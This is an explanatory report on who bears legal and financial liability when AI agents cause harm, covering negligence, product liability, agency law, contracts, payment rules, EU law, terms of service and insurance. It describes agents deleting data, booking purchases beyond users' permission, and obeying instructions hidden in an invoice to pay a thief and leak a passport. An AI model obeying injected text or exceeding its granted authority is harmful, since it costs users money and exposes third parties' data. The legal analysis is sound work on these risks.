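Goldman recognises that website operators need some power to refuse visitors to stop hostile attacks, but he expects them to claim more than they need. Amazon says it is protecting its customers and systems. It also has a commercial motive because, as Masnick points out, an agent sent to buy toilet paper will ignore everything else the shop wants to sell. A rule that let websites exclude any agent for any reason would protect that commercial interest as much as it protects customers and systems.

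## Who is liable for the loss

Victims rarely get compensation under anti-hacking law for a deleted folder, a payment to the wrong account or a leaked passport, so they usually need a civil claim against a person or company that can pay. The agent owns nothing and is not a legal person. Anna Collard of the security company KnowBe4 adds, in TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, that an agent can't appear in court or hold a legal duty.

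A victim may be able to show that somebody was careless or that the agent was a defective product. She may also argue that whoever put the agent to work is liable for what it does, as an employer is for its staff. Sometimes the dispute is about whether a contract or payment that the agent made binds the user. Courts developed the rules on these questions for people and simpler machines.

Anthropic has warned potential investors that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents, and that the legal framework is uncertain. The warning appeared in an early version of its share prospectus, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports two of the questions Anthropic left open: whether an agent's actions count as a product,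 a service or something else, and when they bind whoever deployed it.

Anthropic filed the public version of its IPO filing on 26 October 2026. The filing lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure to warn among the possible claims, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

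A company has good reason to list every risk in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over one it left out, so Anthropic's warning about liability for AI agents does not show that it expects to lose such cases. But Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* says that after such a break-in, the attacked company and its workers, customers and shareholders could all try to sue.

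### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her a foreseeable kind of loss.

A duty of care is easiest to establish for injuries and damaged property. California's general rule, set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. But agents mostly cause financial losses, and American and English courts seldom let people recover purely financial losses from a stranger in negligence. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California rejected claims from Los Angeles businesses that had lost trade when a gas leak drove residents away. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as the one between an accountant and her client. If an accountant's agent causes her clients a financial loss, they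 would therefore usually find it easier to sue her than the agent's developer, because they have had no dealings with the developer.

American judges sometimes decide whether someone took reasonable care by using a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose the accountant receives 50 hostile emails a year, each with an independent 0.2% chance of making her agent send out clients' passports, and a leak would cost the clients $30,000. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10%, so P × L is nearly $3,000. Moving the passports to a folder the agent can't open might take her an hour, so she would be careless not to do it. In court, the parties would argue over P, because nobody has measured it for her mailbox.

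A court may find published advice easier to use. Collard argues that if an agent had privileges it did not need, the "misconfiguration" could become evidence of a breach of duty. A client's lawyer could also quote Microsoft's warning against running OpenClaw on an ordinary workstation. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz add that what seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are firmer (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). Hengesbaugh says in *Thought for the week* that regulation might help careful companies, because a company that had met a legal standard could argue that it had done its duty to the people harmed.

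Causation is harder to prove because agents behave inconsistently. The victim has to show that the harm probably would not have happened if the defendant had been careful. Repeated trials can help show this. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, repeating the user's instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. If a developer had carelessly failed to repeat the instruction, the probability that this omission caused a particular deletion would be about (30 − 13)/30, or 57%, assuming that repeating it never causes a deletion. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so the claim would narrowly succeed, but with so few sessions the true figure could easily be below 50%. Most victims also can't afford to commission an experiment.

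To prove foreseeability, the victim need only show that the defendant should have expected this general kind of harm. A developer's argument that nobody would expect an agent to delete a live database during routine work is much weaker than it was before 2025, because of the Replit and PocketOS incidents. An attacker's involvement does not necessarily excuse the developer, because people can be liable for failing to guard against a foreseeable crime. Developers publish warnings about prompt injection, so they would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

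### Whether an agent is a product in American law

In most American states, the seller of a defective product can be liable without proof of carelessness. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design, or warnings. For a design defect, many courts require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

These rules do not clearly cover software. The American Law Institute's influential summary of product-liability law, published in 1998, defines a product mainly as something tangible, though it allows courts to include other things that people buy and use in a similar way. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot app as a product in a case brought by a mother whose son died by suicide. She limited this to claims about the app's design, not the ideas expressed in its conversations. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle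 in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has brought a similar claim against OpenAI.

The Florida judge's distinction would help people harmed by agents, because a developer would struggle to describe deleting a folder as an idea rather than an action carried out by software. They could also cite evidence of safer designs. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the same Claude model overstepped far less often in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, than in Claude Code. But the researchers had switched off Claude Code's separate permission checks, so Anthropic's lawyers could reply that the product on sale already had the safer design.

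Even if an agent counts as a product, strict product liability may not cover the victim's loss. It mainly covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, while courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. Money sent to a thief is usually a purely financial loss. It is less clear whether deleted files count as damaged property.

### Treating the agent like an employee

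An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. The victim has to prove the wrong and its connection to the job. Similarly, a principal (someone who appoints another person to act for her) is bound by contracts that person makes within the authority she gave or appeared to give.

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and owes them loyalty, so an AI agent does not qualify. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Courts could still apply agency law to AI agents by analogy.

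The main argument for treating an AI agent like a human assistant is fairness to the victim. If an accountant's assistant sent a tax return to the wrong client, the accountant would be liable even if she had chosen him carefully. If software makes the same mistake, the client suffers the same harm, and the accountant has saved the cost of an assistant's salary. If the law didn't apply the analogy, a business could reduce its liability by replacing staff with agents. Anat Lior, a law professor, argued for strict liability on similar grounds in 2020. Agency law has also long dealt with assistants who have the key to a safe but no authority to open it. An AI agent's permissions can similarly let it do things its user hasn't authorized.

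The main objection to treating an agent like an employee is that an employer's liability depends on a wrong by the employee. Software has no duties, so a court would have to ask what a careful person would have done in its place. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, proposed objective standards of this kind in 2024. The comparison works if an agent sends a tax return to the wrong client, but less well for mistakes no person would make, such as missing an instruction because a summary left it out.

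The user also has less control over the agent than an employer has over an employee. The accountant can't train the model or inspect how it makes decisions, while the developer can change its behaviour overnight. A cloud agent serves the user's purposes but runs on the developer's machines and under the developer's rules, so a court could plausibly treat either the user or the developer as the principal.

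The analogy is therefore most convincing when a business uses an agent to serve clients who never chose it. It is much harsher on a person whose agent books the wrong hotel. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of America's Federal Trade Commission, seems to see the same difficulty. According to the Free Press Journal, he rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable, but he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

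Two decided disputes come close to the question. In one, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It based the award on the airline's negligence, so it did not need to compare the chatbot to an employee.

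The same year, an American court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. The court reasoned that Workday, to which employers had delegated part of their hiring, was the employers' agent. PYMNTS instead describes the software as the agent. The ruling could help people sue developers that take over a business's work, but it does not make software a legal agent. Neither dispute involved an AI agent with broad permissions on a user's computer.

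### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from answering any of these claims by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Technology and business groups opposed the bill, AB 316, while the state's labour federation supported it.

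The law does not make anyone automatically liable. The victim must still prove her claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

AB 316 may be narrower than it looks. It stops a developer from arguing that the agent decided by itself, but the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and might support both arguments with the same evidence. The law matters most when the defendant admits that the harm was foreseeable but denies responsibility because the agent made the choice. It covers users as well as developers, so the accountant could not use that defence against a client either.

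### Contracts an agent makes

Suppose an agent orders the wrong printer. The seller wants to be paid but cannot know what the user told the agent. To enforce the contract, the seller has to prove that the order is legally the user's.

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start or respond to an action without a person reviewing it. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew at the time. New York has its own law. A federal statute also recognises contracts made through electronic agents if the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound.

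UETA's drafters had programs with fixed rules in mind, though they noted in their commentary that software might one day act autonomously. Under the Act, an electronic order is attributed to a person if it was "the act of" that person, which can be shown with any kind of evidence, including the results of a security check. A valid login shows that the order came through the user's account, but it is weaker evidence that the user agreed to the purchase. The law firm Lowenstein expects authority, attribution and evidence to be among the main legal questions about autonomous agents.

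The Act also lets an individual cancel a purchase if she made a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent and that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must act promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. This rule protects someone who types 100 instead of 10. It may not cover a wrong number entered by her own agent, because the mistake was not hers in the ordinary sense. She might then have to rely on the general law of mistake.

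Singapore's highest court considered a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, two parties' programs traded at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. This made sense because the program always gave the same response to the same input. A developer's knowledge is a much poorer guide to what a language model will do when making a particular purchase.

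A seller that deals honestly with an agent logged in to a user's account will usually have a stronger case than the user. Even if Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without the employee's agreement, as she complained, the host could still have relied on the booking. Her better claim would be against Meta, because Muse went beyond what she had allowed.

### Payments nobody approved

Separate rules decide whether a bank must refund a payment. In the United States, a consumer generally loses no more than $50 to unauthorised electronic transfers if she reports a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of learning of the loss. After that, the limit rises to $500, and she may lose more if she takes more than 60 days to report a transfer shown on her statement.

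A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If the consumer gave that person the means to use her account, the transfer generally counts as authorised until she tells the bank to stop. The clearest case of an unauthorised transfer is one made by a thief who steals an agent's token and uses it himself. If the agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake, no other person has started the transfer, so the bank will probably treat it as the consumer's own. If a thief causes the payment through prompt injection, he does not enter the account himself, and a court could find the transfer either authorised or unauthorised.

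These consumer rules do not cover the accountant's business account. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a business usually bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The business can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the culprit did not get in through the business's own systems or staff. The accountant could hardly prove that if a hostile email had manipulated the agent on her laptop.

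Under the EU's payment rules, liability depends largely on whether the payer consented. Banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment promptly, though the payer may have to bear up to €50. A record of a correct login does not by itself prove consent. But a grossly negligent payer can be liable for the whole loss, and banks can agree on less protective terms with business customers. Some member states give the smallest businesses the same protection as consumers.

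### The EU's new product-liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product-liability law from 1985. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the old law still covers earlier ones. OpenAI and Meta announced the European launches of dots and Muse only days before the change, so they could argue that the first versions fall under the old rules. However, the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and a software update can be a substantial modification.

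Under the directive, the maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive fits an agent that deletes a folder better than one that gives bad tax advice.

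A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the EU directive's introduction, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

Developers might argue that everyone now knows agents can be misled, so the public isn't entitled to expect an agent that never is. This argument is reasonable for a single failure by a well-protected agent, but weak if the developer left out protections that its competitors use. A maker can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is unlikely to work for prompt injection, because developers have known about it for years, even though they can't yet fully prevent it.

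The rules on updates suit agents well. If a defect came from an update, or from the lack of a security update, within the maker's control, the maker usually can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale. An attacker's use of the defect does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim, but the victim's own negligence can, such as failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

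Once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible, a court can also order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including logs, in a form she can understand. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Another presumption applies when a case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

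The directive's main weakness for users of office agents is that it covers few types of loss. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, so a client that is a company gets none.

| Loss to an individual | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Deleted family photos that cost money to recover | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop used for both work and private life | Yes |
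| Damage to a laptop used only for work | No |
| Deleted data used for work, even partly | No |
| Money sent to a thief, with no other damage | No |
| A leaked passport or private message | No, though data-protection law may help |

The directive takes full effect only once member states write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Another seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. More states have probably acted since.

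If a state is late in implementing the directive, a victim generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim may be able to seek compensation from the state. Some national differences will remain even after every state has implemented the directive. Finland, for instance, will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

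In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of what this one leaves out. It would have helped victims who had to prove fault by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business that loses client files or money to a faulty agent must therefore rely on contract or national negligence law, under its own country's rules of evidence.

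### Who answers for free software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software from a non-profit organisation normally qualifies, so the foundation behind OpenClaw is probably exempt. OpenAI's support for the foundation doesn't by itself make the program commercial. The foundation could lose the exemption if it charged for OpenClaw, or collected users' personal data for purposes other than improving the program's security, compatibility or ability to work with other software.

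The exemption does not cover commercial products that use the code, so a company that builds OpenClaw into a paid service is liable for defects in the free code as well as in its own. This gives the company a reason to check the code or pay someone to maintain it, while volunteers avoid liability they could not afford.

A user who installs OpenClaw herself may still have a claim against the supplier of its model, because a paid model is a commercial product. But she would have to show that the model was defective, and a missing login check in OpenClaw is not a defect in the model. OpenClaw's developers don't take control of a model merely by letting users connect one. OpenClaw, the agent with the best-documented flaws, may therefore leave the accountant with the fewest people to sue.

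American law has no equivalent general exemption. Strict product liability usually applies to commercial sellers, so a volunteer is an unlikely target. A volunteer could be sued for negligence, but would rarely have enough money to make the case worthwhile.

### The accountant's three possible losses

In the first version, text hidden in an invoice makes the accountant's agent send $8,000 to a thief and email him a client's passport. The thief owes the accountant and the client compensation, but they may never find him. In the United States, the accountant would probably bear the $8,000 loss herself, because the business-account rules favour the bank and her loss is purely financial. In Europe, the product directive would not help her recover the money either. She could ask her bank for a refund by arguing that she never consented to the payment, though her contract with the bank might weaken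 that claim.

The client would sue the accountant. An American client would have to prove that the accountant was careless to give one agent access to both passports and outgoing mail, and that the leak caused a real loss. In 2021 the US Supreme Court made it harder to win damages in federal court for a mere risk of future harm. A European client has a better claim under data-protection law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a business must prove its security measures were appropriate, and that a person's well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Neither client has an easy claim against the developer.

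In the second version, she never updates her agent, and an intruder wipes the laptop through a flaw that a free update had fixed months earlier. This makes her carelessness much easier to prove. An American client whose records were lost could sue her for professional negligence. If she sued the developer over her own loss, a court would probably reduce or reject her claim because she had ignored the update.

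European law would treat the accountant's personal and work files differently. If the agent was a commercial product sold after the new rules began, its manufacturer might owe her the cost of recovering her family photos, reduced for her negligence, but nothing for the client folders. It is less clear whether a client could claim for private letters in those folders, because the client uses them privately and the accountant uses them for work. If a court allowed the claim, the manufacturer could not reduce it because of the accountant's failure to update, since that was not the client's fault. If the agent was OpenClaw itself, there would probably be no manufacturer to claim from.

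The third version involves no attacker. The agent misreads a request to tidy up, deletes one client's bank statements and sends another client's tax return to the wrong person. The employee analogy matters most here. If a court treats the agent like an employee, the clients need only prove the mistake, but if it treats the agent as a tool, they must also show that the accountant was careless in choosing it, setting it up or supervising it. German lawyers disagree about a similar question, whether the rule that makes a business responsible for the people it uses to perform a contract should also cover machines.

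Her own claim against the developer would depend on whether a safer design would have stopped the deletion. In the United States, she would also have to overcome the limits on recovering financial losses. In Europe, the directive would exclude the statements because they were work data, even if the defect were clear. She could recover the cost of replacing them only through her contract with the developer or a negligence claim under national law.

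### Proposals for strict liability

Several scholars propose strict liability, which would make someone pay for a loss without proof of carelessness or a defect. In 2024 Gabriel Weil proposed that American courts treat training and using some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, as they already treat blasting with explosives. He was mainly concerned with catastrophes, and the comparison with explosives fits poorly when an agent deletes a folder. Lior's proposal fits ordinary office work better because it makes whoever uses the agent liable. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's later proposals did not include it.

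Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what a careful developer or user would have done, which is the hardest part of a negligence claim. Developers would also have a reason to prevent mistakes that no court would yet call negligent. They would have to consider how widely to offer an agent as well as how carefully to build it, because each additional user could bring more claims.

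The strongest objection to making developers strictly liable is that, although they can make the model safer, only the user decides whether to give it thirty clients' passports. Users would have less reason to limit permissions if the developer always paid in full, but if they always paid themselves, they would be paying for errors they could neither predict nor correct. Strict liability could also drive small developers out of business, and it would not help a victim who can't show that the agent caused the loss.

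A workable rule could divide liability by what each party controls. The developer would pay for losses caused when an agent broke a clear limit set by the user, and the user would be liable to third parties for losses caused by giving the agent access it did not need for the job. Courts would still have to decide cases like Matt Robb's, in which the agent stayed within its permission but the user had understood that permission to mean something else.

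## How contracts and insurance shift the loss

Whoever is liable for a loss owes compensation for it, but the person left out of pocket in the end bears the loss. If a thief hides an instruction in an invoice and an accountant's AI agent follows it and sends him $8,000, he is liable for all of it. If nobody finds him, the accountant bears the loss unless her bank, the developer or an insurer pays. Contracts and insurance policies, which few people read before something goes wrong, largely determine in advance who bears the loss.

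### Terms that make the user responsible

OpenAI added a clause on agents to its terms around 30 September 2026, the day after it launched dots, according to *GPT Builder Sole Responsibility For Content* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users "responsible for actions they [the dots] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also set suitable limits, review what a dot does, watch their accounts and promptly report payment errors to the bank.

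The clause does not distinguish between an action the user wanted and one she had forbidden, so OpenAI could cite it even when a stranger's email had misled the dot. The user could reply that a payment to a thief was not made "on your behalf" in any ordinary sense, and courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them.

Anthropic's terms are more specific about access. Under a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, users must make sure, before they let Claude into another service, that they have "the authority to grant such access" and that granting it respects any duty of confidentiality. The accountant may have trouble meeting the second condition, because her clients gave her their passports in confidence.

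Meta took a similar approach with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it bought in early 2026. Days after the purchase, Moltbook's new terms made users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Meta has already changed its terms for Muse under pressure from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA began talks with Meta weeks before Muse's UK launch on 24 November, and said afterwards that Meta had made the terms "fairer for consumers". Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the CMA did not specify which clauses had changed, has not formally approved Muse and may still intervene.

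OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence of fewer than 200 words. It provides the program "as is" and excludes all liability on the developers' part. Its only condition is that anyone who copies the code keep the copyright and licence notice, so the user owes the developers no indemnity and has not agreed to arbitration.

Services that agents sign in to have begun to write their own terms on who is responsible for an agent's actions. Under Unity's *Terms of Service*, which cover software for making games, a breach by an AI agent using a customer's login counts as the customer's breach. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, makes users "fully responsible" for everything an agent does with credentials they gave it. Its maker also disclaims liability for losses from an agent's "unintended autonomous behavior", according to ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for AI Agent Actions*.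 A user can therefore have accepted responsibility for the same mistake to both the agent's developer and the service where the agent made it.

### Caps, indemnities and arbitration

The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, with the two versions in its *Europe Terms of Use*. "Europe" here means the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

| | Outside Europe | Consumers in Europe | Business use in Europe |
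|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None ("as is") | Reasonable skill and care | Reasonable skill and care |
| Most that OpenAI will pay | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | No fixed cap | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Damages for lost data | Excluded | No blanket exclusion | Excluded |
| Must the user indemnify OpenAI? | Only businesses | No | Yes |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration | Local courts | San Francisco courts |
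| Governing law | California | The user's home | California |

If the accountant pays $20 a month, the cap is $240, or 3% of the $8,000. To recover even that, she would first have to prove that OpenAI was liable. The cap would be the same if she lived in Dublin or London, because she uses the agent for her business.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. A business that uses ChatGPT on these terms promises to cover OpenAI's costs without limit, including lawyers' fees, when outsiders bring claims related to the business's use of the service.

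Arbitration replaces the court with a private decision-maker. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and small-claims courts remain available. Those who don't opt out also give up the right to join a class action, in which many people with similar losses sue together. Class actions matter most for small claims, because few people would hire a lawyer to recover $240.

Large customers get more balanced terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that OpenAI and the customer both give up claims for indirect losses, and another ConductAtlas record quotes exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. OpenAI also indemnifies its API and Enterprise customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless, for example, the customer ignored the safety features provided. That indemnity was designed for generated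 text and pictures. It does not cover a company whose agent deletes a database or emails payslips to the wrong person, although agents are more likely to cause harm in these ways.

### Where the law overrides the terms

American law permits most of these terms. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration clauses, including ones that rule out class actions. Some states restrict disclaimers of warranties on consumer goods, but it is unclear how far those rules apply to online services. California does not let a company limit its liability for fraud or deliberate injury, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that this applies to caps on damages. But when an agent pays the wrong person, the company usually has not committed fraud or deliberately injured anyone.

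In the EU, an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer. A 2019 directive on digital services also gives consumers a right to a service that works as it should, even if they pay with personal data instead of money, and a contract cannot remove that right. The directive provides for repair, a lower price or cancellation, and leaves damages to national law. But a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability for losses covered by the new product-liability rules.

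Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 comes closest to addressing deleted files. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the trader must repair it or pay for it. Lawyers could still argue over whether a cloud agent counts as digital content or a service, which is subject to different rules.

These European rights mostly apply to people acting outside their trade, so they give the accountant little protection. British courts can also strike down unreasonable limits in standard business contracts, but OpenAI's choice of California law may prevent them from doing so in hers. The strongest protections therefore don't cover many of the users who hold other people's confidential information.

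The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells British businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that the CMA treats the agent's conduct like an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is the regulator's reading of consumer law, and a court could disagree.

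### The client who signed nothing

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. The client whose passport leaked never accepted OpenAI's terms, so the $240 cap does not limit what he can claim from OpenAI, and he doesn't have to arbitrate. A contract can benefit outsiders, as OpenAI's cap does by expressly protecting its suppliers, but it can't take away an outsider's rights.

The indemnity can still shift the cost to the accountant. Suppose the client sued the developer and won $30,000. The developer could then ask the accountant to reimburse the whole sum and its legal fees, while she could claim at most $240 from the developer. California courts are reluctant to let a company use a generally worded indemnity to pass on the cost of its own active negligence, so she would have a decent defence if the developer's carelessness had caused the leak, though she would have to pay to make it.

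### Whether a warning should shift responsibility

Critics argue that such terms put the risk on people who cannot judge it. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from the position of an EU consumer and found that all six disclaimed the quality and suitability of the service. Users must accept these terms to use the services, though earlier research had shown that people don't understand such terms well. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, calls some of the resulting duties unworkable. For example, it says users are responsible for the legality of their inputs, while the service checks those inputs with filters that users can't inspect or adjust.

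The same complaint applies well to agents. OpenAI requires "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", but the accountant doesn't know how often a hidden instruction would get past her agent. She also can't review everything an always-on agent does without losing the time it was supposed to save. According to Axios, Meta's executives accept that constant approval requests lead people to approve by reflex. A developer that knows this can't rely much on the user having clicked "Allow".

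The developers' best reply is that only the user can decide what to connect, because the developer doesn't know what is in the user's folders and few customers would want it to look. If the developer paid for every loss, people who kept their agents away from sensitive files would pay higher prices to cover the losses of those who didn't.

This reply justifies holding users responsible for the access they grant, but not for everything the agent does with it. The wording of the warning also matters, because a general statement that agents make mistakes gives the user nothing to act on. If she read, while connecting her mailbox, that anyone who emails her can try to give the agent orders, and that excluding one folder would protect the passports, she would have a real choice and it would be fair to hold her to it.

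### What ordinary insurance covers

A small business may have several policies that could apply to an agent's mistake. General liability insurance covers injury to other people, damage to their physical property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. Professional liability insurance covers clients' losses from errors in the business's work. Cyber insurance usually pays to investigate a break-in, notify the people affected and restore data. Cover for stolen money is often an optional add-on with a lower limit.

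For years these policies covered AI without mentioning it. The law firm Fenwick explains that a cyber policy could cover a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology company's professional policy could cover a software error. Insurers are now adding explicit wording about AI, more often to exclude it than to include it.

The most influential wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the analytics company Verisk that writes policy templates many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional general liability exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. CG 40 48, set out in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.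 CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy for products and finished work.

All three exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. If an agent deletes a file or pays a bill, the insurer probably has the better argument for applying the exclusion, because the definition depends on what the system can do and American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly. A policyholder might argue that neither act creates content.

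*Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, from Insurance News, reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, warns that the CG 40 47 exclusion is starting to appear on policies and may leave gaps that customers don't notice. Neither article gives the number of policies that now contain CG 40 47.

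These forms take away less of the accountant's cover than they appear to, because general liability policies commonly exclude lost electronic data and professional errors anyway. She could mainly lose possible cover for the leaked passport as an invasion of privacy. An AI exclusion in her professional policy would be far worse, because that policy is the most likely to pay her clients. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, so she should check for one at every renewal.

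Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured performance guarantees for AI products since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such policies suit companies that can measure how well a tool performed before and after it failed, but not an accountant working alone, who has no such measurements.

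### Valid login, disputed breach

Many cyber policies pay for a security breach only if somebody gained unauthorised access to the insured's computers. A thief who logs in with a stolen token clearly meets that condition. If an attacker instead plants text that the agent follows as instructions, the insurer can dispute that anyone gained unauthorised access, because the agent used a login that its user gave it.

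Her insurer could rely on *Universal American v. National Union*, which New York's highest court decided in 2015. Doctors and others with permission to use a health insurer's computer system had entered more than $18 million of fraudulent claims. The court held that the policy covered losses caused by hackers, but not losses caused by authorised users who entered false information. The insurer could also point to *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where the Ninth Circuit treated the agent as the user's tool, and argue that the accountant's own tool had made the payment.

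A policyholder whose AI agent was tricked into making a payment could cite *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018). In that case, employees wired $4.8 million to criminals who had sent emails disguised as messages from the company's president. A federal appeals court held that the company's computer-fraud insurance covered the loss, even though the employees had made the transfer themselves with valid access. But those emails contained code that made the mail system display a false sender. An invoice containing instructions to the agent can mislead it without interfering with any software in that way, so the ruling may not apply.

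If a policy covers only unauthorised access, the insurer seems to have a somewhat stronger case. Explicit wording can remove the doubt. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition extended its definition of a security failure to include those caused by AI, though even that might not settle whether a misled agent counts as a security failure. The accountant could ask her insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers payments and disclosures by an agent acting on planted text. She would need to ask separately about mistakes the agent makes unprompted, because without an intruder there may be no breach. Only some policies cover accidental deletion, as a "system failure".

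### The accountant's bill

Suppose the hidden text costs the accountant $8,000 in stolen money, $5,000 in compensation to the client and $3,000 to investigate the leak and notify people. Her professional and cyber policies each have a $1,000 deductible, and her bank refuses a refund. In this invented example, how much of the $16,000 she has to pay herself depends largely on the policy wording.

| What the insurers accept | Insurers pay | She bears |
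|---|---|---|
| The theft, the leak and the client's claim | $14,000 | $2,000 |
| The leak and the client's claim, but not the theft | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Nothing, because both policies exclude AI | $0 | $16,000 |

The middle row is realistic because many cyber policies cover the disclosure of personal data even if nobody broke in. In every row, a developer with terms like OpenAI's would owe her at most $240. An insurer that pays can usually take over her claim against the developer, but the cap still applies. If the agent is OpenClaw, the insurer has no claim to take over because the licence excludes liability.

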